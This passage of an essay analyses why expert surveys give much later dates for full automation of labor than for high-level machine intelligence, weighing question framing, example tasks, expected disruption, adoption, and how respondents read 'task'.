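Unsettled opinions also cannot explain why the question about jobs always gets the later date. The gap between the two forecasts is larger than the effect of question form. In 2023, the form changed the predicted wait for HLMI by a factor of two, while the predicted wait for full automation was nearly four times as long as the wait for HLMI. Something in the occupations block must lead people to give later dates, and the lack of a settled forecast only makes them easier to influence.

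The blogger thezvi concludes from the contradiction that readers should mostly use the HLMI date. He thinks researchers were probably "thinking far more clearly" about that question, and he would treat 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with other rounds. He argues that the two dates together would mean that machines outdo people at everything in 2047, including AI research, and the world then carries on more or less normally for two generations. That is a good reason not to believe both dates, but no respondent gave both. The argument also does not show which group was careless. The people asked about HLMI may have failed to take "every task" seriously, a bar that thezvi himself says is high.

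### The questions about particular jobs

AI Impacts originally attributed the gap to the series of questions about jobs that came before the full automation question. Respondents had just named a job they expected to be automated later than nearly all others, so they had a hard case in mind when the survey asked about all jobs. Those asked about "every task" may have pictured something more ordinary.

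Some of the 2016 medians fit this explanation well. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents gave a 50% chance of automating AI research within 50 years, a job they had chosen as likely to be automated late within 100, and all jobs within 90. The estimates rise sharply between AI research and the chosen job, and the estimate for full automation is close to the one for that job.

But respondents gave their forecast for AI researchers earlier in the block, before they had to name a hard job, and it was already ten years later than the other group's 40-year forecast for HLMI. Under the survey's definitions, it should have been no later. The fixed-years answers show more of the gap at this stage, with a median chance within 20 years of 10% for HLMI and 1% for AI researchers.

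The aggregate forecasts are even stronger evidence against the hardest job being the main cause of the gap. In the regional figures from Grace and colleagues, respondents who had studied in Asia predicted that AI researchers would be automated even later than full automation, so the whole gap already appears in forecasts for a single occupation. About half of the gap appears this way among those who had studied in North America. These groups are small, but respondents in the 2022 and 2023 rounds also predicted that AI researchers would be automated later than HLMI.

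Respondents saw all four jobs together in a grid, so the other jobs might have led them to give later dates for AI researchers. They did not simply make each job later than the one before, because retail salespeople came after surgeons in the grid but got a much earlier date. A subtler influence is still possible.

Researchers may also think their own work unusually hard to automate. When the 2023 survey asked for a job likely to be among the last automated, 91 answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical", more than in any other category, and 77 under the sciences. Researchers know the difficulties of that work better than those of driving or selling. But AI researchers also answered the HLMI question, and their own work is surely part of "every task". If they had thought of it, they should have given later dates. So a weaker version of AI Impacts' explanation remains plausible, in which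 merely mentioning one hard job is enough to change the answer.

Psychology experiments offer an analogy, though none tested this survey. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how long they would need for chores such as holiday shopping or formatting a document. Those who first listed the parts gave longer estimates, which were also more realistic because people usually underestimate how long their own work will take. If the occupations block had a similar effect, it may have corrected an underestimate that remained in the HLMI group's forecasts.

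The parallel is loose. The times for the parts of a chore add up, so anyone who remembers more parts should expect the chore to take longer. But machines can master many jobs at the same time, so the date of full automation depends only on the job that takes longest to automate.

Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may make them less susceptible to this effect. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a few examples could move a forecast by decades.

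### Easy tasks as examples

Examples might instead have influenced the HLMI group. The former AI Impacts employee who recorded Grace's broad sense of "task" suggests that these respondents first forecast four narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, most of which researchers expected machines to manage fairly soon. Respondents might then have read "every task" as every task of that sort, which would make HLMI seem close.

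The 2016 questionnaire contradicts this for the first round. The HLMI question came first, while the narrow tasks are labeled "5 of 7" in AI Impacts' printout. The paper on that round also puts the HLMI question in the first set and the narrow tasks in the sixth, and says that respondents got the questions in roughly that order. The forecasts were 77 years apart even though nobody had seen an example task first, so easy examples cannot be necessary for the gap, whatever the order in later rounds.

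The former employee also proposes checking whether people who happened to get easy tasks gave earlier dates for HLMI than people who got hard ones. This would be worth doing for any round in which the tasks came first, but it would not help with 2016, when respondents gave their HLMI forecasts before seeing the tasks.

### A disruption to science

Only the HLMI forecasts assume undisrupted science, so people who expect a disruption can consistently give full automation a lower probability. If q is the chance they give it, and occupations consist of tasks, then for any year t,

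q ≥ 1 − P(FAOL by year t) / P(HLMI by year t).

This gives the smallest chance of disruption that would by itself reconcile the two forecasts. The figures are rough because different groups of people gave the probabilities. The aggregate figures for 2023 are from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method.

| Forecasts compared | HLMI | Full automation | Smallest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 medians, within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
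| 2016 medians, within 50 years | at least 30% | 3% | 90% |
| 2023 medians, within 20 years | 30% | 2% | 93% |
| 2023 medians, within 50 years | at least 50% | 10% | 80% |
| 2023 aggregate, by 2051 | at least 50% | 20% | 60% |

Even on the mildest comparison, this explanation works only if researchers thought that something would more likely than not badly disrupt science by the middle of the century. Their other answers suggest that they didn't. The questions about individual jobs also included no assumption about science, yet respondents evidently expected progress to continue for decades. In 2016, their median estimate of the chance that retail salespeople's work could be automated was 60% within 20 years and 91.5% within 50.

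AI itself could cause the disruption. The 2023 survey asked one group for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Lesser catastrophes could also stop research, but their probability would have to be far higher than these estimates to account for the gap.

The former AI Impacts employee doubts that most respondents had disruption in mind when they answered about full automation. Their version of the survey lacked the instruction about disruption and they never saw the other version, so they would have had to think of wars and collapses unprompted. A few pessimists may have done so, but the missing instruction probably explains at most a small part of the gap.

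### Feasibility and adoption

Respondents may have forecast when full automation of labor would actually happen, not when it would become technically possible, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economic event. The surveyors' own abstract for the 2017 preprint can be read the same way, since Grace and colleagues wrote of a 50% chance "of automating all human jobs in 120 years" without mentioning feasibility. In the text they described the question as one that "emphasized consequences for employment". The fixed-years version of the question also asked how likely it was that full automation "will happen" within a given time.

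Such a reading would make the date much later, because a single exception would prevent full automation. If the law reserved one job for people, as thezvi suggests respondents may expect, full automation would never arrive, however good the machines were. This could also help explain the two camps in the 2023 forecasts, since people who expect such an exception to last would give very low probabilities even for distant years.

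The survey included an instruction about feasibility to prevent this misreading, and the answers about single jobs suggest that many respondents followed it. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities form gave truck driving a 90% chance of being fully automatable within 20 years. This would be a remarkably bold forecast if it meant that companies would have replaced all their drivers by then.

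Respondents also expected AI researchers' jobs to be automated later than HLMI would arrive. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for this part of the gap, because no obvious law or custom reserves AI research for people, and employers have strong reasons to automate it. Expectations of slow adoption may still have pushed back the forecast for all jobs together.

### What counts as a task

Respondents may also have understood "task" and "occupation" as different kinds of work. For example, they may have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, in which case they would expect full automation to come later because it also requires better robots. The term "high-level machine intelligence" might encourage this reading, although its definition covers "every task", with no exception for manual ones.

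The forecasts for particular kinds of work do not support the idea that robotics delays full automation into the next century. In 2016, the jobs with the most physical work got the early dates, while AI research, which is desk work, got the latest of the four jobs. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to fold laundry and assemble LEGO sets within ten years, and to wire a new house within 17. Most of the jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated were also not manual. After computing and science, the largest categories were healthcare, management and the arts, though healthcare includes plenty of manual work.

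The other version is that respondents read "task" narrowly, leaving out the open-ended responsibilities of an occupation. The former AI Impacts employee thinks some difference in how people imagine a "task" is the most likely explanation. The late dates fit the narrow reading, because AI research and management involve many decisions that nobody can specify in advance.

The 2023 survey describes AI research both as a task and as a job. The task is to take a one-sentence research question, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that a machine could do this within 19 years. It placed automation of the AI researcher's job later than HLMI, which was forecast to be 24 years away.

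The narrow reading predicts this, but the standards also differed. Only the question about the job required machines to be better and cheaper than human researchers. That requirement, rather than the open-ended part of the work, such as choosing a question worth studying, may explain some of the difference.

If respondents read "task" narrowly, HLMI does not imply full automation, and neither group made a logical mistake. The definition of full automation calls an occupation "the task", which should have discouraged the narrow reading, but the people who answered the HLMI question never saw that definition.

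Answers to another survey question limit how much of the gap this can explain. AI Impacts asked some respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machine intelligence would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the next thirty years. The median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later rounds. Such machines would almost certainly meet the definition of full automation, which does not require them to be vastly better, so these medians imply at least an even chance of full automation within thirty years of HLMI. A narrow idea of "task" could account for a delay of about thirty years, but the 2016 forecasts were 77 years apart.
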